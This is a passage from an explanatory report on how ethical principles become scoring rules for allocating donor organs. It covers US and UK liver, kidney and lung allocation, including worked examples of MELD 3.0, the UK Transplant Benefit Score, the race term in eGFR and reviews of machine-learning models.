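# Turning ethical principles into procedures for AI-assisted allocation of scarce medical resources

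## What an allocation procedure has to decide

Medical allocation means deciding who receives a treatment when there is too little for everyone who could benefit. Donor organs are always scarce, and intensive-care beds and vaccines run short in a pandemic. In the 1940s, an expert committee gave the new drug penicillin to American soldiers before civilians. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated a few dialysis machines partly on the basis of patients' social worth and dependants. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) describes both cases. For organs, published rules and numerical scores have now replaced much of this committee work, and researchers are testing whether machine learning could improve on the scores.

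In this report, an allocation procedure is the full sequence of steps, by rule, model or person, that determines who receives a scarce resource. Its designers have to replace moral principles such as "help the sickest first" with quantities and rules that staff or software can apply to a patient's record.

Kidneys account for most of the shortage of organs. American hospitals carried out 49,064 organ transplants in 2025, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) by the United Network for Organ Sharing, a non-profit contractor to the national transplant network, whose data it uses. Of these, 27,573 were kidney transplants, 21,052 from deceased donors and 6,521 from living ones, and more than 90,000 people were still waiting for a kidney. New kidney listings also outnumbered transplants in 2024. The official US statistics, in Hart, Schladt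 and Snyder's *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, show 50,481 new listings and 28,492 transplants, including combined kidney-pancreas operations. In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) put the active list at 8,280 patients on 31 March 2026, 6,813 of them waiting for a kidney alone. The full active list had 6,260 patients four years earlier.

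### One kidney, from donor to recipient

Suppose a woman dies in an American hospital and her kidneys are fit for transplant. One of the country's 55 organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs from deceased donors, enters the kidneys' details into a national matching system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for that system under the oversight of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA).

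By then transplant hospitals have already decided who is on the waiting list. Each hospital applies its own criteria, and a patient whom one hospital turns down may get a transplant through another, as a New York kidney specialist explains in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* urges hospitals to apply their criteria consistently and to keep the evaluation transparent, open to revision and based on evidence where it exists. This still leaves hospitals a good deal of discretion. Improving the ranking rule will not help a patient whom no hospital has listed, because the rule ranks only listed patients.

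The next decision is how compatible an organ and a patient must be. UNOS's *Organ transplant* describes the waiting list as a pool of patients with no standing order. For each organ, a computer produces a new ranked list of suitable candidates, called the match run. Blood type and antibodies rule out some candidates on biological grounds, but the rest can be better or worse matches. Persad and colleagues treat the quality of the match as a matter of prognosis, since poorer matches mean fewer lives saved. How good a match has to be therefore depends partly on how much weight survival should have.

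The ranking of the remaining candidates depends on the organ. When Persad and colleagues wrote, American rules ranked kidney candidates mainly by waiting time, with some weight on illness and prognosis, and heart candidates mainly by how sick they were.

The procurement organisation then offers the kidney down the match run. The first candidate's transplant team has to decide quickly whether the kidney suits the patient, and if the team declines, the offer passes to the next candidate's hospital. Teams differ a lot in these decisions, and some surgeons have more experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older, sicker donors. The specialist whom ABC News interviewed cites a large study that found about a 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient gets a transplant. Hart and colleagues report that 29.3% of the kidneys recovered in 2024 went unused, up from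 18.2% in 2013. A high place on the match run therefore helps a patient less at a hospital that is more cautious about accepting kidneys, whatever the ranking rule is meant to achieve.

Out-of-sequence allocation bypasses candidates ranked higher on the match run and gives the organ to someone lower down. It differs from a team declining an offer, which is part of the procedure. HRSA criticised the practice of out-of-sequence allocation in a letter to the OPTN in August 2024, then directed the network to write a definition that analysts could apply to the data. The OPTN finalised that definition only in June 2025.

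Several bodies review the results, mostly in aggregate. HRSA and the OPTN's board use the network's data to write allocation policy, check whether hospitals and procurement organisations comply and measure how each performs, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). A national registry publishes waiting-list activity and transplant rates for each programme. The federal insurance agency CMS certifies the procurement organisations, and a performance rating will determine which of the 55 keep their certification, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). Decertification is rare. In September 2025 the health department announced its first for poor performance since 1984, according to Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026).

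### The principles

Ranking is the step at which moral principles enter most openly. Persad and colleagues examine eight of them, in four groups.

Two of the eight principles aim to treat people equally. Nobody can divide a kidney, so equal treatment has to mean equal chances. The purest form is a lottery, which governments have used for military conscription and for vaccines. A lottery is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores the difference between a patient who would gain 40 years and one who would gain four months. The other egalitarian principle is waiting time, or first come, first served, which some hospitals apply to intensive-care beds. Its defenders call it a natural lottery. Persad and colleagues answer that in practice it favours people who are wealthy, well informed and able to travel. The ABC News report describes a case that fits both descriptions,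 in which a woman in Phoenix received a rare intestine transplant after she joined the lists of more than one hospital. The rules allow this for anyone who can get to the second hospital.

Another two principles favour the worst-off. Treating the sickest first is the usual principle in emergency rooms and carries great weight in allocating livers and hearts. Under priority to the young, the worst-off are those who will have lived the shortest time if nobody helps. Some pandemic influenza plans put infants and children first for this reason. Applied strictly, this principle would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, which most people find wrong.

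The two utilitarian principles, saving the most lives and saving the most life-years, both aim at the greatest total benefit but can favor different patients. Saving the most lives is a reason not to give one patient a heart, a lung and a liver that could save three people separately. Saving the most life-years favors the patient with the better prognosis, even when the number of survivors is the same. The remaining principles give priority for social usefulness, either to workers who make vaccine during an epidemic, because others depend on them, or to past organ donors, because they made a sacrifice.

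Persad and colleagues then base most of their argument on a distinction between insufficient principles, which leave out something that matters, and flawed principles, which include something that does not. An insufficient principle can still be part of a larger system, but including a flawed one makes the whole system flawed. They judge lotteries, youth, lives saved and life-years to be insufficient, and reject waiting time and sickest-first as flawed. Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines the acceptable principles and gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. Critics have charged that it discriminates against children. Persad and colleagues describe the system as a framework and not an algorithm, so it lacks the weights needed to run it.

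Unlike them, professional and official bodies have kept urgency as a criterion. The American Medical Association (AMA) accepts urgency of need in its code of ethics, along with the likelihood and duration of benefit and the change in quality of life, and it rules out social worth. The OPTN works from three broader principles. Utility means producing the greatest net benefit to the community, for example by favouring candidates with longer expected survival. Justice means distributing benefits fairly, for example by giving extra priority to patients whose antibodies make a match hard to find. Respect for persons chiefly concerns autonomy, such as a patient's freedom to refuse an organ. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* comes closer to something a computer could use, because it lists factors for ranking: medical urgency, survival after transplant,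 the candidate's biology, access for patients, and efficiency in placing organs.

Doctors cannot rank patients on medical facts alone, because urgency and prognosis are both clinical criteria and often produce different rankings. Persad and colleagues state that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. The AMA (2025) opinion on transplantation bars non-medical factors, such as income or immigration status, except where they are clinically relevant. This rule is a sound protection against prejudice, but it does not settle how to weigh urgency against prognosis.

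### Two patients, one kidney

Take two invented candidates who are equally compatible with the kidney. All the figures are made up for the illustration.

| | Ruth, 63 | Daniel, 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Time waiting | 6 years | 1 year |
| Risk of death within a year without a transplant | 18% | 4% |
| Expected years alive, of the next 20, without a transplant | 5 | 13 |
| Expected years alive, of the next 20, with a transplant | 8 | 18 |
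| Benefit over 20 years | 3 years | 5 years |

Ruth comes first by urgency and waiting time, and Daniel by age and benefit, meaning the extra life a patient can expect from the transplant over a stated period. A lottery gives each of them an even chance. Counting lives saved favors neither, since one kidney goes to one person. If benefit were measured over one year instead of twenty, Ruth could easily show the larger benefit, because her danger is close and most of Daniel's gain lies years away.

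A defender of sickest-first allocation would say that Daniel can probably wait. If Ruth gets this kidney and Daniel gets the next suitable one, both may live. Persad and colleagues reply that this treats the shortage as temporary. When organs are always scarce, the kidney Daniel gets next year is one that somebody else goes without, and being the sickest today is an accident of timing. This reply seems right, and it counts heavily against ranking by present illness alone. It is a weaker objection to a rule in which urgency is one consideration among several, because the order in which people receive organs still affects how many die waiting. The defender's argument is much stronger in a short surge of demand for intensive-care beds, where the shortage may really end.

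### The doctor's duty and the rule's

Ruth and Daniel each have a kidney doctor, and each doctor ought to want the kidney for their own patient. The AMA's code says that a physician's primary obligation is to their patients' well-being, and that allocation policies can interfere with this obligation. It says physicians should help write fair policies, and does not ask them to ration care at the bedside.

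In *Beyond generic principles*, an essay on the ethics of AI in transplantation, Primc (2026) divides the process into seven stages. Six of them, including the listing of patients and care after surgery, fall mainly under a patient-centred ethics, in which consent and the individual's interest come first. The allocation stage falls under an allocation-centred ethics, which concerns how to divide a common resource among competing claims, a decision in which the public has a stake. The same prediction model can therefore be acceptable at one stage and doubtful at another. Primc suggests that an accurate but opaque model may be tolerable when a patient who has consented to its use is deciding whether to accept an organ offer. For ranking patients against each other, Primc would ask for a more explainable model, even if that made it somewhat less accurate.

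The division into stages is useful, but the stages are not fully separate. The OPTN asks hospitals to balance justice and respect for persons with utility when they assess candidates, before any ranking. Persad and colleagues describe how old or very ill people have been kept off lists that were supposedly ordered by waiting time, which made prognosis an unstated criterion. Ranking rules can also affect how doctors treat patients. In 2018, the OPTN's ethics committee wrote a white paper on doctors who give patients unnecessary treatment solely to raise their priority. Such doctors are loyal to their own patients at the expense of others who are waiting.

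### Four kinds of tool

Four kinds of tool could carry out parts of this procedure, and they are at very different stages of use.

A fixed rule applies conditions written in advance, such as excluding candidates with an incompatible blood type or adding a set number of points for each year of waiting. Applying it requires no estimates from data. A classical statistical score is an equation with a modest number of inputs, which statisticians have weighted using past patients' records. The best-known example is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which ranks American liver candidates by their risk of death. Kidney allocation uses comparable scores for a recipient's expected survival and the quality of a donor's kidney. In 2026, allocation systems rank patients using fixed rules and classical scores.

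A classical score may not be in use yet, however. In October 2026, an American team published a new risk score for heart transplant candidates that uses five laboratory values and four devices as inputs. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.807 for the score, against 0.693 for the six-level system now in force. (AUC here is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who dies without a transplant above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The team has tested the score on past records, but it remains a proposal.

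A machine-learning model also learns from past patients, but it can combine many more inputs in ways that nobody specified beforehand. Researchers have built such models to predict death on the waiting list and how long a transplanted organ will last, and to pair donors with recipients. According to Primc, systematic reviews consistently find that these models predict better than the classical scores, yet the models remain largely in research, development or pilot projects. Better prediction would make the figures in the table above more trustworthy, but people would still have to decide whether Ruth's 18% should count for more than Daniel's five years.

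Large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, are even further removed from the match run. Primc lists only potential uses for them in transplantation, namely administrative support, communication with patients and help with research.

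## Turning urgency, benefit and waiting into measured quantities

Ruth's 18% risk of death and Daniel's five years of benefit were invented, but a real procedure needs figures like these for every candidate, and someone has to decide what they measure. To calculate a figure like Ruth's, a statistician must choose an outcome (death alone, or also becoming too ill for surgery), a time horizon (a year, or three months) and a starting point (the day she joined the list, or the day of her latest blood test). The statistician must also choose which past patients' records to use, and those patients may not resemble Ruth. The principle "help the sickest first" doesn't specify any of these four choices, and changing any one of them can put a different patient at the top of the match run.

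Liver allocation illustrates these choices because the United States ranks candidates mainly by urgency and the United Kingdom ranks most of them by benefit. Both countries use classical statistical scores. On the American kidney list, even the starting date for waiting time depended on an equation, which put Black patients at a disadvantage.

### Urgency: the American liver score

The current American liver score is MELD 3.0, which came into use in July 2023. It predicts death within 90 days without a transplant. The inputs are the patient's sex and five blood tests: bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears; INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots; creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear; sodium; and albumin, a protein that the liver makes. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the formula,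 in which "ln" is the natural logarithm:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

The formula treats bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1 as 1, and creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0. It treats sodium below 125 as 125 and above 137 as 137. Because of the logarithms, the effect of a change depends on the ratio between the two results. At normal sodium, doubling bilirubin adds about 3.2 points whether it rises from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20.

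A hypothetical woman has a bilirubin of 4.0 mg/dL, sodium of 132 mmol/L, INR of 1.6, creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and albumin of 2.8 g/dL.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Female sex | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin: 4.56 × ln 4.0 | 6.32 |
| Sodium: 0.82 × 5 | 4.10 |
| Sodium with bilirubin: −0.24 × 5 × ln 4.0 | −1.66 |
| INR: 9.09 × ln 1.6 | 4.27 |
| Creatinine: 11.14 × ln 1.2 | 2.03 |
| Albumin: 1.85 × 0.7 | 1.30 |
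| Albumin with creatinine: −1.83 × 0.7 × ln 1.2 | −0.23 |
| Constant | 6.00 |
| Total | about 23.5 |

A man with the same blood results would score about 22.1. Years spent on the list add nothing to either score, because each new score is calculated from the latest blood tests.

The sex term corrects a fault in the earlier versions. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women have less muscle on average, so a woman with failing kidneys can have the same creatinine as a man whose kidneys work better. The earlier versions therefore underestimated her risk. According to *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, introducing MELD created sex disparities in access to livers, and women wait longer than men and more often die on the list or become too sick to stay on it. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* puts the underestimate of women's risk at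 up to 2.4 points.

*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports that among German patients who received a liver and were not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 against 1.04 mg/dL) but clearly worse kidney function, with an estimated filtration rate of 52 mL a minute against 69. Correcting for sex raised the women's creatinine to 1.19. In the MELD 3.0 formula, that correction would add about 1.9 points to the score of a woman with an albumin of 3.5, somewhat more than the 1.33 points she now gets. Every woman gets the same 1.33 points, however muscular or frail, and a frail man with little muscle gets none, so the formula adjusts for the average difference between the sexes but still leaves errors for individuals.

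People disagree about whether the sex term in MELD corrects the score or changes what it measures. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, an ethical review of American scores, suggests that some adjustments to MELD seem to contradict its original purpose as an objective measure of disease severity. If the points only correct a biased prediction of death, the objection fails, because the score measures urgency better with them. But the review also lists other reasons people have given for the sex term, including women's greater psychological distress and poorer quality of life after a transplant. Those may be good reasons for extra priority, but they have nothing to do with the risk of dying in the next 90 days, and someone who relied on them would be changing what MELD measures without renaming it.

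The new formula, MELD 3.0, improved prediction very little by the usual overall measure. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports a concordance statistic, a relative of AUC for outcomes that occur over time, of 0.869, compared with 0.862 for the previous version. The review also describes a test on 2019 records in which MELD 3.0 moved 8.8% of the patients who had died on the waiting list into a higher category. Most of the patients moved up were women. For these patients, the change was much larger than the difference in concordance suggests.

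It is less clear whether the formula change has saved women's lives. Early studies estimated at least 20 fewer waiting-list deaths a year. However, *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (2026) found that average survival at 180 days was lower for both men and women after the change than before it. Comparing two periods cannot isolate the formula's effect, and the fall among men suggests that something else changed too, but the finding still weakens any confident claim of success. Women's smaller bodies also limit which livers suit them, which changing the creatinine term cannot fix.

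A score's accuracy also depends on the patient population. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* tested several versions on German patients and found that MELD 3.0 without albumin predicted best for men, while a different score predicted best for women. The UK has its own urgency score, UKELD, derived from patients on its waiting list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that UKELD predicted those patients' outcomes more accurately than MELD and its variants.

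### Benefit: the UK Transplant Benefit Score

In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers to adults. The group was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers. Measuring survival from the operation instead would ignore everyone who dies before transplant, and would make a scheme look better if it transplanted only its healthiest candidates. The group recommended ranking by benefit, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018.

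NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains how the score works. The score applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria, after patients in several higher tiers have been considered. The software excludes candidates whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It then makes two predictions for each remaining candidate with chronic liver disease or liver cancer.

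The Transplant Benefit Score is calculated from two estimates. One is how long the patient would survive without a transplant, which the allocation policy calls need. The other is how long the patient would survive with the particular liver on offer, which it calls utility. The score is utility minus need, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. The calculation uses 16 facts about the recipient, including age, kidney function, bilirubin and, for cancer patients, the size and number of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, such as age and diabetes, so a patient has a different score for every liver.

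Both predictions stop at five years. In symbols, if W(t) is the chance that a patient is still alive at time t without a transplant, and T(t) is the chance with this liver, then

benefit = area under T(t) from 0 to 5 years − area under W(t) from 0 to 5 years.

The area under a patient's survival curve up to year five is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient can expect to live. A patient certain to survive all five years would have an area of 5.

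An example shows the effect of stopping there. Margaret and Tom are invented patients, and for simplicity each has a constant death rate. With a death rate of r per year, the expected time alive over a horizon of H years is (1 − e^(−rH)) / r. Margaret's rate without a transplant is 0.60, so about 45% of patients like her would die within a year.

| | Margaret, 66 | Tom, 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate per year without a transplant | 0.60 | 0.20 |
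| Death rate per year with this liver | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| Expected years alive, of the next 5, without a transplant | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Expected years alive, of the next 5, with this liver | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Benefit over 5 years | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Benefit over 10 years | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 10.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only the time horizon reverses the order of the two patients. Margaret ranks first over five years, but Tom overtakes her at a horizon of about 13 years and leads by a wide margin over a lifetime.

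Tom cannot score higher than Margaret under the five-year limit, however well he does after surgery. He can expect to live 3.2 of the next five years without a transplant, so even one that guaranteed his survival would add only 1.8 years, less than the 2.5 Margaret gains. When most recipients survive five years, a five-year benefit score depends largely on how soon the patient would die without the operation, which is a measure of urgency.

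A lifetime horizon has the opposite fault, because it leaves little room for urgency. Margaret can expect 12.5 years with the new liver, so even if she were certain to die tomorrow without it, Tom would still come first with a lifetime benefit of 35 years. In practice the measure would give strong priority to the young. It would also depend on survival predictions that nobody can check for decades.

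*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients' survival with and without a transplant. It found an average gain of 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69, and 3.7 at 70 and over. The youngest adults gained less than the middle-aged ones because they lived longer without a transplant. The method stops counting survival at a fixed horizon, so these averages omit some of the years that a young recipient may live.

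### The dispute over the UK score

Seven patient charities made a similar point about the UK scheme in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), arguing that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They accepted that the limit was set because statisticians lacked longer follow-up data when they built the score, but said that more data now exist. They also quoted a 2024 modelling study by the surgeon Antony Attia and colleagues, which found that the score's predicted benefit rises with age. In the study, some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

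That finding is more worrying than the reversal in the invented example, where Margaret is in more danger than Tom. An older patient too well to qualify for the list is presumably in no more danger than a severely ill younger one, so a score that rates the older patient's danger as higher may be giving age too much weight in the prediction itself. A longer horizon would not correct that error, although it could hide it.

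PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. Its members report long waits. The only outcome the score considers is survival, and the charities say it omits much of the harm those waits cause. One patient in their statement had such severe itching that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had planned suicide after two years on the list.

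Liver cancer raises a different problem because the scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, then ranks everyone on one list. If one model overestimates survival without a transplant, every patient in that diagnostic group loses priority. In their statement, the charities refer to an unintended consequence of the score for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer, and ask whether a subsequent adjustment worked. They cite *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* in which Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) called for scores whose basis patients and clinicians can understand.

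Liver cancer is hard to capture in a score based mainly on blood tests. In the United States, MELD did not seem to reflect the danger to these patients, so the rules gave them extra priority through exception points. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues for a single benefit model covering both groups, partly because cancer patients have tended to do better than others under the existing exceptions, but acknowledges that transplant professionals have yet to agree on whether benefit should count at all.

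NHS Blood and Transplant answers critics of the UK score mainly with results. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), written by the organisation's statisticians and clinical colleagues, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. It adds that monitoring was continuing, including for signs that some patients might be at a disadvantage.

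Later figures are more mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill to remain on the list within a year of joining it. Since it began, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, an internal monitoring report of October 2025. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of these years, so it is hard to say how much of the variation is due to the score.

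Even the favourable early results do not fully address the critics' concerns. A scheme can reduce deaths on the list while making some younger patients wait for years in misery, and an average over all ages will not show this. Defenders can reasonably reply that a younger patient who waits and survives has lost less than an older one who dies. This seems to me a disagreement about which outcome should count, and survival statistics cannot resolve it.

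NHS Blood and Transplant has since revised the score. Its statisticians got unexpected results when they began updating the estimates, and traced part of the problem to the group of patients used as the baseline. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper for the organisation's Liver Advisory Group, records a decision in spring 2021 to use the most recent registrations, from 2013 to 2016, instead of the earliest single year. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the service set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. Both changes altered patients' priority without any change in their health.

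A formal review then proposed a larger change. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft report, describes recommendations for a needs-based calculation that would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also acknowledged a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting, so one of the outcomes patients most want counted is not yet ready for use in a score.

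Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the end of 2025 the review was complete and the work had moved to implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-authored the 2023 *Lancet* criticism. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. If the new design follows the draft, the UK will have moved from ranking patients by benefit back towards ranking them by need after less than a decade.

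### Waiting: when the clock starts

The Transplant Benefit Score gives no credit for time on the list. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that waiting time does not help to meet any of the three goals the designers considered (need, utility and benefit). The scheme does use waiting time to rank a small group of patients with what it calls variant syndromes, who may suffer badly without being close to death. This requires a rule for when waiting starts. For a variant-syndrome patient who needs both a liver and a kidney, waiting time starts at the earliest of liver registration, kidney registration or the first day of dialysis. For a patient with chronic liver disease who needs the same two organs, it starts at liver registration only.

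In American kidney allocation, the start date matters far more because waiting time carries so much weight. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start collecting waiting time when their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) falls to 20 mL a minute or less. Laboratories calculate eGFR, which estimates how much blood the kidneys filter, from creatinine, age and sex. For years, the common equations also included a term for race, which raised the estimate for Black patients and made their kidneys appear healthier than those of non-Black patients with the same creatinine, age and sex.

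Suppose, with invented figures, that the race term raises a woman's estimate by 16% and that her kidney function falls by 2 mL a minute each year. When her race-neutral estimate reaches 20, the equation with the race term gives 23.2, so her clock does not start. It starts about 1.4 years later, when her race-neutral estimate has fallen to about 17.2, and every patient who reached 20 in the meantime is ahead of her.

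The delay also appeared in data from real patients. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Commonly used estimates matched directly measured kidney function poorly, and leaving out the race term shortened the time to an eGFR below 20. The estimate looked like a biological measurement, and the allocation rule used it to set the date when a patient could start accruing waiting time.

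The OPTN banned race-inclusive eGFR equations in July 2022. The ban helped new patients but didn't change existing candidates' waiting-time start dates, so a second policy in January 2023 required a correction. According to SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry, a hospital has to document that a Black candidate's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The OPTN then backdates the candidate's waiting time to the date of that result.

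In March 2026, Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation of the correction in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering 181,314 kidney candidates, 31.1% of them Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years. The mean gain was therefore about 2.4 years, so a minority must have gained much more than the median. For comparison, kidney patients wait three to five years on average, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

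The researchers used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before a policy and another to the months after, then estimates the immediate jump and any change in the trend. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. Among all other candidates, the initial jump of 0.6 per 1,000 listings was not significant, and the rate then declined by the same amount each month as it did among Black candidates.

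The evidence that the correction increased transplants among Black candidates is fairly strong. Transplants did not jump in the comparison group at the same time, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to a general increase. The later decline among Black candidates was probably due to something affecting the whole list, rather than the benefit wearing off, because everyone else saw a parallel decline. However, this was not a randomised trial, and a second change affecting mainly Black candidates in early 2023 could also have contributed to the rise.

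The correction did not reach everyone the equation had harmed. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for it. Of these, 109 received extra waiting time (median 1.7 years, range one month to 21 years). Another 104 received none because the hospital did not have the laboratory results that the rule requires. Nine had died, and 26 had already received a transplant.

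The records are unlikely to be missing by chance. The correction depends on blood tests from before kidney failure, but patients who received no time back more often had only recent tests from maintenance dialysis. People who saw a kidney specialist early are more likely to have the older tests on file. The correction therefore works best for patients who already had better care, and some of those with the least care must have lost waiting time that they can no longer document.

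### What machine learning has added

The most useful survey of machine-learning models for liver allocation is *Transforming liver transplant allocation with artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Pruinelli, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which includes 20 studies from a search covering 2002 to June 2023. Two of the studies predicted urgency, defined as death or dropout on the waiting list. Most of the others predicted how long the patient or the graft would survive after surgery, and none of the 20 predicted benefit. The reviewers found no model in clinical use and no single method that was consistently best.

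Reported performance varies widely. A neural network trained on 57,544 American patients predicted death within 90 days of a transplant with an AUC of 0.703. A later model, trained on 62,556 patients from the same registry to predict the same outcome, had a reported AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. A gap this large between models trained on similar data calls for an independent check before anyone relies on the higher figure. In a third study, of 39,189 American transplants, the best performer was logistic regression, a classical method, with an AUC of only 0.654.

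Models have often performed poorly when tested on new patients. One deep-learning model had a concordance of 0.82 during development and 0.57 in testing, not much better than guessing. An international team built 90-day mortality models from American, Canadian and British registries and found that they performed poorly when moved from one country to another. Pruinelli and colleagues report that few studies used outside data for validation. None described how it dealt with bias between groups of patients, a serious omission after the experience with creatinine and eGFR.

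Overall accuracy can also mislead when the outcome is rare. An early Spanish model of graft survival at three months was right in 89% of cases, but its minimum sensitivity, the share of cases it classified correctly in its worst category, was 14%. If that category was the failed grafts, as seems likely, the model missed most of the cases a surgeon would want to know about.

Better data would probably help. Nearly all the studies used data from a single point in time for each patient, and only one measured change over time, as the difference between MELD score at listing and at surgery. Of two patients with the same score today, one may be improving while the other gets worse, and hospital records could show this where a national registry often does not.

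The deeper cause of the lack of benefit models is that a patient's benefit cannot be measured directly. That would require knowing both how long the patient lived with the transplant and how long the same patient would have lived without it, and the records contain only one of the two. Analysts also cannot simply compare people who had transplants with people who did not, because doctors and allocation rules chose the first group for reasons connected with survival. The most urgent patients also tend to leave the untreated group early because they receive an organ. The same difficulty affects the UK score. Pruinelli and colleagues suggest causal methods, which try to estimate the missing outcome under stated assumptions. A larger model without such assumptions would not solve the problem.

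Pruinelli and colleagues favour benefit as the goal, and their ideal model would maximise the survival of all patients from the time of listing. This is a defensible moral position, but the 20 studies do not establish it. If a hospital ranks candidates using a model trained to predict survival after surgery, healthier candidates will tend to rank higher, whereas a model that predicts death on the waiting list will place sicker ones higher. Both models could be accurate, and someone would still have to choose between them, just as someone would have to choose the time horizon for Margaret and Tom even with perfect forecasts. Researchers have mostly chosen to predict survival, partly because registries record it. Few records could be used to train a model to predict how badly a patient sleeps.

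## Weighing principles against each other in one score

The UK liver score can subtract need from utility because both are measured in years of life. Many other claims on an organ have no common unit. A lung patient may be close to death, be a child, have once donated a kidney, or be in a hospital near the donor's. A composite score makes such claims comparable by rating each candidate on every claim, multiplying each rating by a weight, and adding the results.

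The United States has ranked lung transplant candidates by a composite score since March 2023. The OPTN calls the approach continuous distribution because it places all candidates on one scale instead of sorting them into groups. The lung score is a fixed rule that takes two of its inputs from classical survival models and uses no machine learning.

The system it replaced did sort candidates into groups, such as those who shared the donor's blood type and were within 250 nautical miles. Within each group it ranked them by the Lung Allocation Score, for which Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give the formula:

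Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1,095

W is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and P is the number of days they can expect to live in the year after a transplant. The formula counted a day lost on the waiting list twice as much as a day gained after surgery. Distance and blood type were not part of the formula, so they could override it completely.

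### The formula and its weights

OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* sets out the current rule. Each candidate has eight ratings between 0 and 100%, and

score = (weight 1 × rating 1) + (weight 2 × rating 2) + … + (weight 8 × rating 8).

The weights add up to 100, apart from rounding. The OPTN changed them in May 2026, and its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives both versions.

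| Component | Weight until May 2026 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over 1 year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over 5 years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies against other people's tissue | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

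Each component also needs a rating scale. Survival after transplant has a straight line: expected days alive in the first five years, divided by 1,826. Urgency has a curve:

urgency rating = (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) / 24

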